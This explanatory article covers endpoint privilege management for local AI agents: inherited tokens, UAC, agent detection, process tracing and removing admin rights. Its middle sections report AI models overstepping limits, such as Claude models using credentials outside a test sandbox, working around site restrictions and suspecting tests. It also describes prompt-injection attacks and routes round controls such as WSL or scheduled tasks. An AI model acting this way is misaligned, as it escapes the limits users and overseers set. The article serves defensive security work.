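# Endpoint privilege management that checks an AI agent's requests separately from its user's rights

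## Why an AI agent starts with its user's rights

Endpoint privilege management (EPM) is security software for endpoints, the laptops, workstations and virtual desktops that people work on. It removes users' permanent administrator rights and grants higher rights to particular programs or tasks by policy. EPM vendors now also recommend it for AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to choose actions, such as running commands or editing files, and then carry them out. A coding assistant that changes a repository and runs the tests is one example.

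*Using Endpoint Privilege Management with local AI agents*, BeyondTrust's guide to its own product, describes a default in which the agent runs as the signed-in user, with that user's permissions and credentials, and creates no separate identity in the operating system. The agent can therefore open any file the user can. This default follows from how operating systems have assigned rights for decades, and anyone who wants to check the agent separately has to work against it.

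### Accounts, process tokens and inheritance

An operating system grants access by account, with little regard for a program's purpose. Windows links each running program to an account through a process token, a record attached to the program. Windows creates a token after verifying the user's password, and every program that runs on the user's behalf carries a copy. According to Microsoft's *Access tokens*, the token includes identifiers for the user's account and groups, along with the privileges that go with them. When a program tries to open a file, Windows compares these identifiers with the file's access list, which sets out what each account or group may do with the file.

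O'Reilly's *What Is a Token?* explains that a new process inherits a copy of its parent's token. Suppose a developer opens a terminal and starts a coding agent in it, the agent starts PowerShell, and PowerShell starts a package installer. All four programs run with the developer's token, although the developer started only the first two. A program and everything it starts, directly or through other programs, form a process tree. Unless something intervenes, the whole tree has the rights of the person who started it.

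Windows applies one more test before it consults the access list. According to Microsoft's *Mandatory Integrity Control*, each token carries an integrity level of low, medium, high or system. Standard users get medium and elevated users get high. A new process takes the lower of the user's level and the executable file's level. By default, a program cannot write to anything above its own level, even where the access list would allow it. This protects parts of the system from a user's programs, but it does not protect the user's documents from the user's agent, because Windows treats a file without a label as medium and the agent normally runs at medium too.

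macOS and Linux get to the same place with simpler parts. Each process carries a numeric user ID and some group IDs, a child process receives copies from its parent, and the system compares them with the owner and permissions of each file. The root account passes nearly all of these comparisons. A user who needs root for one command types `sudo` in front of it. The sudo program looks the user up in a rules file, usually asks for the user's own password, and runs the command as root. After a correct password it commonly skips the question for some minutes, and the rules file can waive the question altogether, so an agent working in a developer's terminal may find the way to root already open. BeyondTrust also mentions sudo as a protection in some macOS and Linux setups, where it keeps an agent out of the user's personal files. Presumably this works by starting the agent as a different, weaker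 account, which sudo can also do.

### User Account Control

Even when a Windows user is an administrator, the programs they open start without administrative privileges. This is because of User Account Control (UAC), the feature that dims the screen and shows a Yes/No question before a program makes system-wide changes. According to Microsoft's *How User Account Control works*, when a member of the Administrators group signs in, Windows creates a full administrator token and a filtered token, which holds the same information about the user but without the administrative privileges and group identifiers. Windows runs the desktop, explorer.exe, on the filtered token. Programs the user opens inherit from explorer.exe, so they also start on the filtered token, at medium integrity.

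An agent that an administrator opens in the usual way therefore does not hold administrator rights. It does hold them if the user starts it from a terminal that is already elevated, if someone has switched UAC off, or if the user is signed in to the built-in Administrator account, which needs no elevation, according to Microsoft's *User Account Control*. *AI agents can inherit local admin rights* (2026), a blog post from Netwrix, another EPM vendor, wrongly states that an agent runs with administrator rights whenever the user's account has them.

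The agent can still easily reach those rights through elevation, which means running a program with administrator or root rights it would not otherwise have. If the agent launches an installer that needs the administrator token, Windows switches to the secure desktop, which only Windows processes can reach, and shows a consent prompt. If the user selects Yes, the installer runs with the full token. The agent's own process stays at medium integrity, but Microsoft's *UAC distilled* explains that anything an elevated process starts is also elevated, with no way to go from a full token back to a filtered one. So if the agent asks to elevate a command shell to run a script and the user approves, every line of that script runs with administrator rights.

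With the secure desktop on, an agent that operates the mouse and keyboard cannot press Yes itself, so the user has to. Delinea's *Securing Local AI Agents*, the documentation for an EPM product named Verify Privilege Manager, says the agent inherits "the administrator's distance to" a full token. It describes that distance as a single prompt, which the user will probably approve because they asked the agent to do the work. Delinea offers no measurements of how often users approve, but the claim is plausible. The prompt also gives a careful user little help. Windows colours it according to the publisher of the program requesting elevation, so a request to elevate a Microsoft-signed shell looks respectable whether a person or an agent decided to make it.

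When a standard user's agent runs the same installer, a credential prompt asks for an administrator's name and password, and a standard user normally has neither. Microsoft recommends that everyone use a standard account as their primary account, partly for this reason. Microsoft also lets organisations require administrators to enter credentials instead of clicking, but this adds only a little friction because administrators know the password. For security purposes, a user's rights therefore include any the user can get by answering a prompt.

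### What EPM did before agents

If everybody is a standard user, people have to call the help desk when they need to install a driver or run a tool that requires administrator rights. EPM developed to solve that problem. Delinea's product, for instance, removes users from the local Administrators group and then gives the rights back selectively, by rule. According to Netwrix, such a rule specifies which installer, applet or action may run elevated, which users may run it that way, and for how long. A rule might let the finance department elevate only one printer installer this week.

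To apply such a rule, the software has to recognise the program, usually by its path, file hash (a fingerprint of its contents), and publisher or signing certificate. Delinea's software also uses the program's command line and parent process. The rule can then allow, block, elevate or restrict the program, or make the user give a reason or wait for approval.

The rule describes a program and a user but does not specify who chose the action. Most software never needed that information, because a person clicked and the program ran code that its vendor had written and tested. Anyone who knew the program and the user could largely predict what would happen next. Shells and script interpreters were the exception, since PowerShell, for example, runs whatever script it receives. Administrators learned to write tighter rules for these programs.

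Agents turn that exception into the normal case. The user is the same, and the program may be an ordinary copy of a script runtime such as Node.js, but the next command depends on how a model reads a prompt, a document or a web page. Netwrix argues that this breaks the assumptions under which IT departments manage privileged software. Delinea takes nearly the opposite view, that local agents are not a new kind of program and that the risk exists mostly because users had standing administrator rights for the agents to inherit. Delinea is right about the mechanism, since the process token works as it always has, but Netwrix has the stronger argument about predictability. Both positions lead to the same first step, which is to remove the administrator rights. They differ on the risk that remains afterwards, because Delinea's product by design does not stop an agent that acts within the user's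 existing permissions. How much that risk matters depends on how often agents do things that their users did not ask for.

### Why an agent deserves less trust than its user

Sometimes an outsider is the cause, through prompt injection, which is text in a file, web page or message that an agent reads and wrongly follows as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives a harmless example in which a recruiter's system asks a model to score CVs, and one candidate's CV contains a hidden instruction to approve it for interview. Developers can prevent SQL injection, a similar weakness in databases, by keeping commands and data apart. A language model has no such separation, because it predicts the next token (here a word or part of a word, not a process token) from all the text so far, instructions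 and data alike. David C thinks it very possible that nobody will ever fully fix this, and advises designers to concentrate on safeguards that limit what the system can do and contain no language model.

An EPM rule is a safeguard of that type. The post also cites a principle from an exchange between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model's privileges should drop to those of a party while it processes information from that party. Taken literally, this means an agent that opens a stranger's repository should have no rights on the laptop, because the stranger has none. By default, an agent on an endpoint instead starts with its user's rights.

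NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* describes injection through outside content as the primary threat to coding agents. Help Net Security's *Mozilla warns of indirect prompt injection risk in AI coding agents* (2026) reports a demonstration in which Mozilla researchers prepared a code repository with normal-looking setup instructions and no malicious code. An agent that followed the instructions gave the attacker an interactive shell with the developer's own privileges. The attack needed no elevated privileges, because an ordinary process could access the developer's credentials and configuration files.

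It is harder to say how often injection works. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on command-line tasks such as debugging and deployment, inside isolated containers, with hostile instructions planted in material the agents would encounter. Twelve of its 56 attack scenarios attempted privilege escalation, for example by creating an administrator account. A language model acting as judge counted an attack as successful only if the injected text changed what the agent did or decided. On average, 19.6% of attacks succeeded, ranging from 3.2% for the most resistant model to 41.9% for the least. But the average includes small and old models such as Llama-3.2-3B and GPT-3.5-Turbo, and even the newest models tested are behind those on sale in late 2026.

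*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models. To succeed, an attack generally had to make the agent take a harmful action and leave no sign of it in its final reply. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates between 0.5% and 8.5% of attempts. Dziemian and colleagues treat these results as an upper bound for single-turn attacks of this kind, not as a real-world frequency, because competitors could see the conversation they were attacking and knew which action they had to trigger. Even a 0.5% rate is not very reassuring for a program with access to someone's credentials, because an attacker can try again, and in the competition successes kept accumulating roughly in line with attempts.

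An agent can also go beyond its task when nobody has attacked it. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (November 2026) reports Anthropic's tests of its own Claude models. Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a sandbox (a closed-off test environment) that it had deliberately weakened. Claude Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5, 5.1% for Sonnet 5.5, 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5.

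Most of these scenarios had no solution inside the sandbox, so the percentages measure how often a model crosses a boundary when that is the only way to finish, not how often it does so on an ordinary working day. The drop from 39% to 3.1% is large, and someone setting a policy today should give it weight, but 3.1% of 1,800 scenarios is still more than fifty crossings. Mythos 5.2 also voiced suspicion more often than other recent Claude models that it was in a test, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real settings harder to predict.

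Milder versions have appeared outside such purpose-built tests. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes cases, some from evaluations and some from Anthropic's own internal use, in which Claude models couldn't complete a task as given and worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic describes most of this as persistence and considers the real-world impact minimal. The pattern still matters to anyone configuring EPM, because a blocked installer is also a restriction, and a persistent agent may look for another way to install the software.

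### What "independent of the user's rights" can mean

Vendors and security teams who want to treat an agent separately from its user may have quite different designs in mind.

The most modest option is to lower the agent's rights. The agent still runs as the user, but the EPM software starts it with a process token that contains no administrator privileges, even if the user has them. This limits what the agent's own process can do, but the agent can still ask for elevation and the user can click Yes. Delinea therefore handles elevation requests through a separate control and says that most customers will want both.

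Another design is to judge the agent's requests by a separate policy. An agent request is any attempt by the agent, or by a program in its process tree, to run something, open something or obtain elevation. An agent policy is the set of rules for deciding these requests. Under such a policy, the developer could install a debugger by hand, but if the agent started the same installer, the software would block it or hold it for approval. The agent would still be using the developer's account, so the software must be able to distinguish the agent's requests from the developer's.

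The most thorough option is to give the agent its own operating-system account. Its process token then no longer carries the user's identifiers, and it cannot open the user's private files unless someone grants it access. NVIDIA recommends running a coding agent's tools as a separate user where possible. EPM does not provide this separation by itself; BeyondTrust states that its product does not turn AI tools into a separate security identity. Someone has to create the account and decide which of the user's files the agent needs to do its work.

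## Telling the agent's requests apart from the user's

EPM software can apply a separate policy to an agent only if it can tell which requests come from the agent. The process token carries the user's identifiers whether the user or the agent makes the request, so the software has to rely on the same evidence as other EPM rules, namely a program's path, file hash, publisher certificate, command line and parent process.

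The quality of this evidence depends on which of four forms, as distinguished by Delinea, the agent takes. The operating system treats installed applications, such as the Claude desktop app or the code editor Cursor, as ordinary signed programs. Command-line tools, such as GitHub Copilot's, often arrive through a package manager like npm or Homebrew. Scripted agents run under Node.js or Python. Containerised agents run in an environment where the operating system limits the files, programs and networks they can reach. EPM software on the endpoint usually detects only the container software.

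### Path, hash and publisher certificate

A path rule matches any program at a given file path. It fails if someone copies the program elsewhere or puts a different program at that path. In its guidance on Australia's application control requirements, Microsoft therefore accepts path rules only with a condition about file system permissions.

Coding agents often fail that condition because they are installed in the user's folders. On macOS and Linux, the standard installer for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, puts the launcher and program files in the user's home directory. The user can change those files, and so can the agent, since it runs as the user. Installing the agent from a Linux package manager avoids the problem, because upgrades then need elevated privileges and the files generally go in folders that only root can change.

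A hash rule still matches a file that has been copied or renamed, but any change to the file's contents produces a new hash. Administrators must therefore update the rule with every new version, according to Microsoft's *Select the types of rules to create*. Claude Code's standard installation checks for updates at startup and periodically while running, installs them in the background and switches to the new version at the next start. A hash rule for it may therefore stop matching within days.

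When an update changes the agent's hash, the damage depends on the rule's purpose. If the rule allows only known hashes, the updated agent can't start and the user complains. If the rule applies a stricter agent policy to known hashes, that policy no longer covers the updated agent, and perhaps nobody notices. An organisation can prevent both problems by switching off the agent's automatic updates, for which Anthropic provides a setting, and distributing new versions itself.

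Publisher certificates are a more durable way to identify a program. The publisher signs the file cryptographically, and any later change breaks the signature, but a new version from the same publisher has its own valid signature. Microsoft's *Working with AppLocker rules*, part of the documentation for a Windows application control feature, recommends publisher rules where possible because they still work after a program is updated or moved. A rule that specifies only the publisher matches all the company's software, so administrators usually add a product or file name.

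Not every agent has a usable signature, though. Anthropic signs Claude Code for macOS and Windows, but on Linux it signs a list of checksums and its package repositories instead of the individual binaries. This lets people check what they downloaded but gives EPM software no publisher to look up when the program starts. Short-lived signing certificates can also cause trouble, even when the signature is valid. Keeper Security, another EPM vendor, added support for them in its August release so that its software would keep identifying legitimately signed agents, according to its release notes, *Endpoint Privilege Manager 2.1* (2026).

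### Scripts and editor extensions

A path, hash or certificate identifies the running program, which for a scripted agent is the runtime. The same copy of Node.js can run a coding agent or a web server, and all three identifiers are the same in both cases. The command line differs because it normally includes the script's location. Delinea therefore tells administrators to match node.exe together with the agent's entry script and its install path.

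BeyondTrust is more cautious, saying that its product cannot always distinguish between scripted agents, which update often and share a runtime, unless the organisation deploys them in stable, well-defined locations. This caution seems right, because whoever starts a program chooses the text of its command line. A developer can change that text while running the same agent, either by renaming the script or by starting it from a small wrapper.

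Looser matching, such as searching the whole command line for a fragment of text, catches more variants but also catches unrelated commands that contain the fragment. It can also be a security problem. According to Keeper Security's *Endpoint Privilege Manager 2.1.1* (2026), the September release hardened this kind of matching so that an unprivileged user could not run code as root.

A single agent can also come in more than one form. Anthropic distributes Claude Code through npm, the package manager for Node.js, but the npm package installs the same native program as the standalone installer. That program does not use Node, although an administrator might reasonably expect it to run under node.exe. Keeper Security detects the Claude plugin for the code editor VS Code as bun.exe, which is another JavaScript runtime. A rule for "Claude Code" may therefore need three or four versions to cover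 everyone in a development team.

Agents that run as editor extensions are even harder to identify. According to Microsoft's *Extension Host*, VS Code on the desktop runs local extensions in a Node.js process called the extension host. This process has the same permissions as VS Code, and extensions can use it to read and write files, make network requests and start other programs, according to Microsoft's *Extension runtime security*. If an agent extension and a spell checker both open a file, both requests come from the extension host, with the same path, hash, certificate and command line. Delinea says its product cannot see which extension is running, and refers customers to device management or the editor's extension policies.

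Microsoft's *Agent Host architecture* describes a new process dedicated to running agents, separate from the extension host. EPM software could use this separation to tell an agent from an extension such as a spell checker. It is less useful for telling agents apart, because the adapters for Copilot, Claude and Codex all run inside the same Agent Host process. The Agent Host can also run on a remote machine. The agent's commands then run there too, so EPM software on the user's laptop can't check them.

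Some agents still use the older arrangement. According to Microsoft's *Choose an agent harness*, VS Code's original built-in agent runs in the extension host and will remain available until February 2027. OpenAI also offers Codex as an ordinary extension.

### A registry of known agents and a score for the rest

Writing and maintaining these rules by hand is a lot of work, and the rules cover only the agents the administrator has heard of. Keeper Security's *Endpoint Privilege Manager 2.0* describes two automatic methods, one for known agents and one for everything else.

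The software recognizes known agents by comparing running programs with a signed registry of process names, paths, publisher certificates and network fingerprints. Keeper Security's *Agentic AI Policy* adds file hashes to these identifiers. Keeper does not define a network fingerprint, but it is presumably a characteristic pattern of connections. The registry covers commercial agents, including Cursor, Claude Code and Amazon Q.

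Storing several identifiers for each agent also lets the software detect partial matches. If a program matches a registry entry but has the wrong certificate, the software raises an alert for attempted spoofing. However, somebody has to add each agent to any such list, so a script that a developer wrote last week will not be on it.

For unlisted programs, the software calculates a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a program behaves like an agent. Keeper Security mentions five signals:

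- traffic to language model APIs, the services through which programs send text to a model
- access to model files
- signatures of known agent frameworks
- chains of subprocesses that suggest tool use
- access to credentials

Suppose a Python process sends text to a model provider, starts a shell, reads the output and sends more text to the provider. It is probably an agent, even though its name is only python.exe.

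Ordinary software can also produce each of these signals. A translation program calls a model API, a build tool starts long chains of subprocesses, and a Git client reads credentials. Several signals together are stronger evidence than any one alone, but an agent may not produce all of them. For example, if an agent reaches its model through a company's internal gateway, the software may not recognise the traffic as model traffic.

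Keeper's documentation does not give the signals' weights or any error rates. It labels the score a percentage likelihood, and a policy can set a minimum score, but Keeper offers no evidence that 90% of programs that score 90 are agents. For now, it is safer to treat the score as a ranking of how likely programs are to be agents.

Administrators can correct the results by dismissing a false match, keeping a list of exclusions, flagging an application as an agent by hand, or promoting a high-scoring program to the registry.

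After detecting an agent, the software issues it an identity separate from the user's. Keeper ties this identity to the model version and the hash of the agent's code, and a change to either makes it invalid. This guards against someone swapping the program, but an agent that updates itself every few days will need a new identity just as often. A buyer should therefore ask how Keeper renews identities.

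### How quickly detection takes effect

Keeper has made two statements about speed that are easy to confuse. According to the 2.0 release notes, the software detects and lists known agents "within 60 seconds of process start". In a press release dated 7 July, Keeper Security (2026) states that every application receives a score, and that any application above the threshold falls under the agent policies "the moment it runs".

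The statements do not strictly contradict each other, because the release notes describe adding an agent to an inventory and the press release describes applying a policy. Still, it would be odd if looking up a known agent took up to a minute while judging an unknown one was instant. Most of the signals behind the score come from behaviour. A program that has never run on any of the organisation's endpoints has not called a model or started any tools, so there is little to score when it first runs.

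The press release's claim is more plausible for later launches, when the software may already have a score for the application. On the first launch of an unknown agent, some requests will probably go through under the user's rules before the score rises. If the policy had to wait a minute for the inventory, even a known coding agent could run dozens of commands in the meantime.

According to Keeper Security, release 2.1, from 5 August 2026, loads information about known agents at startup, so that the first launch of an agent gets an "instant response". This suggests the first launch used to be slower. Keeper gives no new figure to replace the 60 seconds, and preloading does not help with agents that are not in the registry.

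### Choosing a threshold for the score

Even an accurate score produces many false matches if few of an organisation's applications are agents. The following numbers are illustrative and do not describe Keeper's product or any other.

Suppose an organisation has 10,000 different applications on its endpoints, of which 50 are agents. With a low threshold, the software detects 90% of the agents and wrongly flags 2% of the other 9,950 applications. With a high threshold, it detects 60% of the agents and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others.

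| | Agents found | Agents missed | False matches | Share of matches that are agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low threshold | 45 | 5 | 199 | 18% |
| High threshold | 30 | 20 | about 10 | 75% |

With the low threshold, the false alarm rate is only 2%, but more than four out of five matches are wrong because there are 199 times as many ordinary applications as agents. With the high threshold, most matches are right, but 20 agents are missed and continue to run under their users' rules.

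The better threshold depends on what the software does after a match. If it only records the match, someone can review the 244 applications in a few days and exclude those matched by mistake. If it blocks the application or interrupts its user, 199 ordinary applications stop working properly at once, and the organisation may well switch the feature off.

A registry makes the high threshold much more attractive. Suppose it already identifies 40 of the 50 agents, so that the score only has to find the other ten. At the rates above, the low threshold finds nine of them, for a total of 49 agents with 199 false matches. The high threshold finds six, for a total of 46 agents with about ten false matches, so it misses only three more agents than the low threshold. This assumes that unlisted agents are as easy to detect as listed ones, but they may be harder, since many will be home-made scripts.

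False matches also keep appearing after the first clean-up, because people install new applications and old ones change. In September 2026, Keeper Security was still adding exclusions to improve classification.

### Tracing a request back to the agent

Recognising the agent's own program isn't enough, because most agent requests come from other programs. Suppose an agent starts PowerShell, which then starts an installer that needs administrator rights. Both are ordinary programs, so a rule that checks only the installer's parent process will miss the agent.

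The software therefore has to trace the request through the process tree. It finds the parent of the installer, then the parent of PowerShell, and continues until it reaches a program it recognises as an agent or the top of the tree. If the developer had opened PowerShell from the desktop and run the same installer, the software would have found no agent and applied the user's rules.

Keeper Security's *Agentic AI Privilege Elevation Policy* separates elevation requests made by an agent process from those made directly by the user, and applies a different policy to each. Administrators can apply the agent policy to all of the agent's subprocesses or only to some, such as cmd.exe and powershell.exe. The narrower setting causes fewer interruptions, but presumably lets requests from the agent's other subprocesses through under other rules.

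Tracing becomes unreliable when a process in the middle has exited. Windows records a process's parent only by its process ID, and Microsoft's *Win32_Process class* warns that this ID may belong to a process that has ended, or to an unrelated one that has since received the same ID. In an example from Microsoft's *Why is CreateToolhelp32Snapshot returning incorrect parent process IDs all of a sudden?* (2015), process A starts process B and exits, and Windows then gives A's old ID to a new process, C. Anyone who looks up B's parent now finds C, which did not start B.

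The post also describes a customer's application that appeared to be the parent of wininit.exe and csrss.exe, two core Windows processes. If that application had been an agent, EPM software with the same fault would have treated parts of Windows as the agent's subprocesses. The opposite error can also occur. If an agent's helper exits and an ordinary program receives the helper's process ID, the agent's remaining subprocesses appear to belong to that program.

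Comparing start times can expose a false parent link, because a parent process must start before its child. But the comparison doesn't identify the true parent. On Linux and macOS, when a parent process exits, the system assigns its children a new parent, usually process 1, which also removes the link to the original.

A more reliable method is to track the agent's processes from the start. On Windows, the software can put the agent in a job object, a group of processes that Windows maintains and whose members a program can list. It can also record each process and its parent when the process is created, so that the record survives after the parent exits. Keeper Security says that since release 2.1 the Windows version of Keeper can trace detached subprocesses to the application they came from, even when the intermediate process has exited, but it does not specify the method.

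The same release fixed a more serious problem, which someone had reported through Bugcrowd, a platform companies use to invite outsiders to report security flaws. A flaw in how Keeper's software identified an agent among a process's ancestors made it possible to gain higher privileges on an endpoint. The software now checks both the version information inside the program file and the file's trusted signature. Anyone can put false version information in a file they build, but a trusted signature ties the file to a publisher.

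Keeper has not published details of the attack, but the flaw shows that tracing is part of the security boundary. If a policy lets an approved agent elevate certain programs without a prompt, an attacker has a reason to make a malicious program look like that agent's subprocess. If the agent policy is stricter than the user's rules, the attacker would instead want to hide the program's connection to the agent.

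Tracing can also go wrong without an attacker. On Linux, some desktop applications the user had opened inherited an agent restriction from earlier, unrelated activity, until Keeper Security fixed this in release 2.1.1. The same release made process ancestry tracking on Windows more accurate, including for Claude. These fixes are a good sign that Keeper is maintaining the feature, but they also mean that some requests were handled under the wrong policy for at least the first two months after Keeper announced it.

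Some agent requests come from processes outside the agent's process tree. A program can use Windows Management Instrumentation (WMI), a Windows administration interface, to have a system service start a process, which makes the new process a child of the service. Release 2.1.1 extended Keeper's file access controls for agents to processes started this way.

Shared terminals make the agent's requests harder to tell apart from the user's. According to GitHub (2026), the April releases of VS Code let Copilot agents read from and write to terminals that are already open. If an agent types a command into the developer's own terminal, the command's parent is the developer's shell. The process tree is accurate, but the command appears to come from the user because the process information Windows stores does not include who typed it. This may become less common, since Copilot sessions now run commands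 by default through a built-in shell tool separate from the editor's terminal, according to Microsoft's *Use tools with agents*.

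## Taking administrator rights away from the agent

Once EPM software can recognise an agent, the simplest thing it can do is run the agent as a standard user, even if the person who started it is an administrator. The agent still uses the person's account and files, but it can no longer change the operating system.

The idea is much older than AI agents. Microsoft's *Implementing Least-Privilege Administrative Models* quotes a 1999 guide that tells users to log on with the minimum permissions their current task needs, partly to protect against malicious code. *Process rights*, from Delinea predecessor Thycotic, applies the idea to individual programs. Its example is the web browser, which, like an agent, constantly processes material from strangers.

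### Lowering the process token

Verify Privilege Manager, which IBM sells and Delinea documents, has an action called Remove Administrative Rights. According to Delinea, an agent subject to this action runs at medium integrity with no administrator privileges in its process token, whatever rights its user has.

According to Delinea's *Adjust Process Rights Action*, such an action can remove group identifiers from the token, such as the one for the Administrators group. It can also remove Windows privileges, which permit things that the access list of a file or folder does not govern. When Delinea's software elevates a program, the new token contains 25 of these privileges. A minor one lets the program change the time zone, while very powerful ones let it load drivers or read any file for backup purposes, whatever the file's access list says.

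Taking administrator rights away from the agent often changes little, because an administrator's agent usually starts on the filtered token. It matters when someone has turned UAC off or the developer launched the agent from an elevated terminal. Developers can easily launch it that way by mistake, so the rule is still worth having.

Medium integrity also leaves the user's other programs exposed. Delinea explains that a process can inject code into another process at its own integrity level or below. An agent at medium integrity therefore can't inject code into an elevated installer, but it may be able to inject code into the user's mail program, which normally also runs at medium integrity.

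Exceptions for other software can weaken this protection further. Delinea gives the example of Adobe's applications, which organisations often elevate by rule but which need medium integrity to work with programs the user has started. Such an application has administrator rights but runs at the same integrity level as the agent, so its integrity level no longer protects it from the agent. Administrators should check for such exceptions before relying on the agent's lower rights.

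Delinea also offers a much stricter setting, the restricted SID (security identifier, the label Windows gives an account or group). Under this setting, Windows checks access against both the token's normal identifiers and a restricted list, and grants it only if both checks succeed. Delinea warns that a program running this way cannot open network resources such as file servers and may not work properly. A coding agent probably could not edit its own repository until someone changed the folder's access list.

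### Why elevation requests need their own rule

Even with the agent's token lowered, an administrator can approve the consent prompt for an installer that the agent has launched, and the installer can then make the change the agent was attempting. Delinea therefore controls elevation with a separate policy that applies at the time of the request.

A rule that denies elevation requests isn't enough by itself either, because an agent started from an elevated terminal already has administrator rights and never needs to request them.

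Delinea's Windows procedure for running an approved agent without administrator rights has three steps:

1. Identify the agent with a filter, for example one that matches its signing certificate and install path.
2. Create a policy for that filter with the Remove Administrative Rights action, and apply it to the developers' computers.
3. Optionally, add an action that stops the agent from managing local user accounts.

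Delinea concludes that the agent now "cannot escalate". That is right if the developers are standard users, because they have no administrator password to enter at the prompt. If they are still administrators, these steps don't stop them from approving the agent's request. The organisation then needs a fourth step, a rule that denies elevation requests from the agent's process tree or holds them for approval.

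Removing the developers from the Administrators group would be simpler, and Delinea also recommends it. Lowering the agent's token would still be useful afterwards, because an EPM rule may elevate a developer's terminal for a legitimate task, and an agent started in that terminal would otherwise inherit the elevation.

### Blocking changes to local accounts

The optional step deals with what an agent could do if it obtained administrator rights. Even if it had them for only a few minutes, it could create a new administrator account, as one of the attacks in *INFUSE* tried to do. The account would remain after the elevated program closed, and a rule written for the agent's programs might not apply to someone who signed in with that account.

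Blocking commands that contain `net user /add` won't reliably stop an agent from creating a local account, because PowerShell's New-LocalUser command does the same job. Delinea's *Restricting Management for User Accounts and Local Groups* adds that PowerShell can also use the account management classes in .NET, Microsoft's programming framework, or compile a small C# program that calls Windows directly. A language model can write any of these versions in seconds, and a persistent agent may well try another if the first one fails.

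These methods all end in calls to the same few Windows functions, such as NetUserAdd, which creates an account. Delinea's software therefore blocks the functions instead of the commands. Its two actions, one for users and one for groups, together cover 14 functions, including those that delete accounts, change passwords and add members to groups. The block works whatever language the program is written in, and even if the program is elevated.

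However, it works only in the processes the administrator has applied it to. To block the `net` command, for example, the policy must cover both net.exe and net1.exe. When an agent uses New-LocalUser, the command runs in PowerShell rather than in the agent's own process, so a policy that covers only the agent may miss it. Delinea advises administrators to check that the actions apply to elevated processes that can call arbitrary functions or start other elevated programs. For a coding agent, that means every shell and script runtime it can start.

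An agent with administrator rights could get around a block at this level by having a process outside the policy make the change, for example by scheduling a task, so Delinea's claim that nobody can bypass it is too strong. Delinea acknowledges that a similar block on file access misses the lower-level calls that Node.js makes. Blocking the functions is still much better than matching command names, but it is best treated as a backup for the rule on elevation.

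### Controlling what the agent starts

EPM software can stop an elevated program from passing its elevation to the programs it starts. When Delinea's software elevates an agent, the agent's child processes do not automatically inherit the elevation. Microsoft's EPM product, part of its Intune device management service, lets administrators either elevate every child of an elevated process or require each child to match its own elevation rule. Microsoft's *Configure elevation policies and rules* recommends the second option for most deployments.

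Inheritance is an option mainly because of installers. Netwrix's *When to Use "Apply to Child Processes"* suggests it for software installation, since a setup program has to unpack and run other programs. It advises against inheritance for programs such as Registry Editor and Acrobat Reader, because a user could start another program from a dialog box in the elevated one.

A coding agent is an extreme case of this because most of its work is starting other programs. Lagonsin (2026), in *BeyondTrust launches AI agent security on Pathfinder*, reports data BeyondTrust's researchers collected from early customers, whose coding agents requested about 1.28 million shell commands over four weeks in response to roughly 132,000 prompts, or nearly ten per prompt. If an agent with administrator rights passed them on to the programs it started, all its commands would run with those rights.

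BeyondTrust's *Why "AI Coworkers" Make AI Agent Identity Governance Essential on Endpoints* describes an example policy that allows Claude Code but makes its child processes run without elevated privileges. If the agent needs to install something, elevating that installer is safer than elevating the agent, because only the installer's child processes then need to inherit the rights.

EPM software can also prevent child programs from starting at all. Delinea suggests stopping the agent from starting shells such as cmd.exe and powershell.exe. Judging by the BeyondTrust figures, this would keep a coding agent from doing much of its job. An agent without a shell could also often do the same things with a Python script.

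BeyondTrust's product lets administrators specify which child processes an approved agent may start. This is stricter than listing forbidden programs, but many permitted developer tools start other programs. Package managers run installation scripts, and Git can run scripts before or after a commit. The policy therefore has to cover the whole process tree, not only the programs the agent starts directly.

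The case for blocking wsl.exe is stronger. It opens the Windows Subsystem for Linux (WSL), a Linux environment inside Windows. Delinea's software cannot apply rules to individual processes in WSL, and BeyondTrust's does not monitor activity there, so an agent that moved its work into WSL would escape most of the controls in this section. If the rule applies only to the agent's process tree, developers can still open WSL themselves.

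### Protected folders and macOS privacy settings

BeyondTrust's EPM software can stop agents on Windows from modifying operating system folders, Program Files and other folders the organisation considers valuable. A standard user normally can't change the system folders, so for those folders the setting matters mostly when something in the agent's process tree runs elevated. The software also protects some of its own registry entries, and administrators cannot configure this protection. Without it, an elevated agent might be able to alter the rules that restrict it.

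macOS has privacy settings that go further, because they can deny an application something its user is allowed to open. An organisation controls these settings through Privacy Preferences Policy Control (PPPC) payloads, which are sets of rules that its device management system sends to each Mac. BeyondTrust presents them as operating system controls to use alongside EPM, and Delinea's product does not create them.

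According to BeyondTrust, PPPC payloads can deny an application access to:

- the Desktop, Documents and Downloads folders
- removable drives
- photos, contacts, calendars and reminders
- the camera, microphone and screen recording
- Full Disk Access, a broad permission that covers protected data from other applications

A company could therefore keep an agent's desktop app out of the Documents folder while the user continues to work there. Removing administrator rights can't keep the app out, because opening a document does not require them.

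PPPC payloads can also deny an application AppleEvents, which let it control other applications, and Accessibility, which lets it operate the user interface. Denying these is particularly important for agents, because an agent that can't open a document itself might otherwise make another application open it.

The folder settings don't cover the hidden folders directly under the home folder, where developers' SSH keys and cloud credentials are usually stored. They cover only Desktop, Documents and Downloads. Command-line agents are also harder to restrict than desktop apps, because macOS generally attributes a command-line tool's file access to the application that launched it. If a developer runs an agent in Terminal, Terminal's permissions usually apply, and denying those would also restrict the developer's own commands.

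### What the agent can still do

With these controls working, an agent cannot install drivers or system services, change protected system files or interfere with other users' accounts. A mistake or a prompt injection is then less likely to compromise the whole computer. But the agent can still do nearly everything a standard user can. BeyondTrust's guide states that EPM does not prevent agents from acting within normal user permissions and cannot distinguish those actions from the user's own.

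In a March press release, BeyondTrust (2026) went further than the guide, claiming that its EPM software ensures AI tools "can only execute actions permitted by policy". This is true in a narrow sense if the policy permits everything a standard user can do. Many readers would expect the software to check each action, but the guide describes no such check, so the guide is the safer basis for an administrator's planning.

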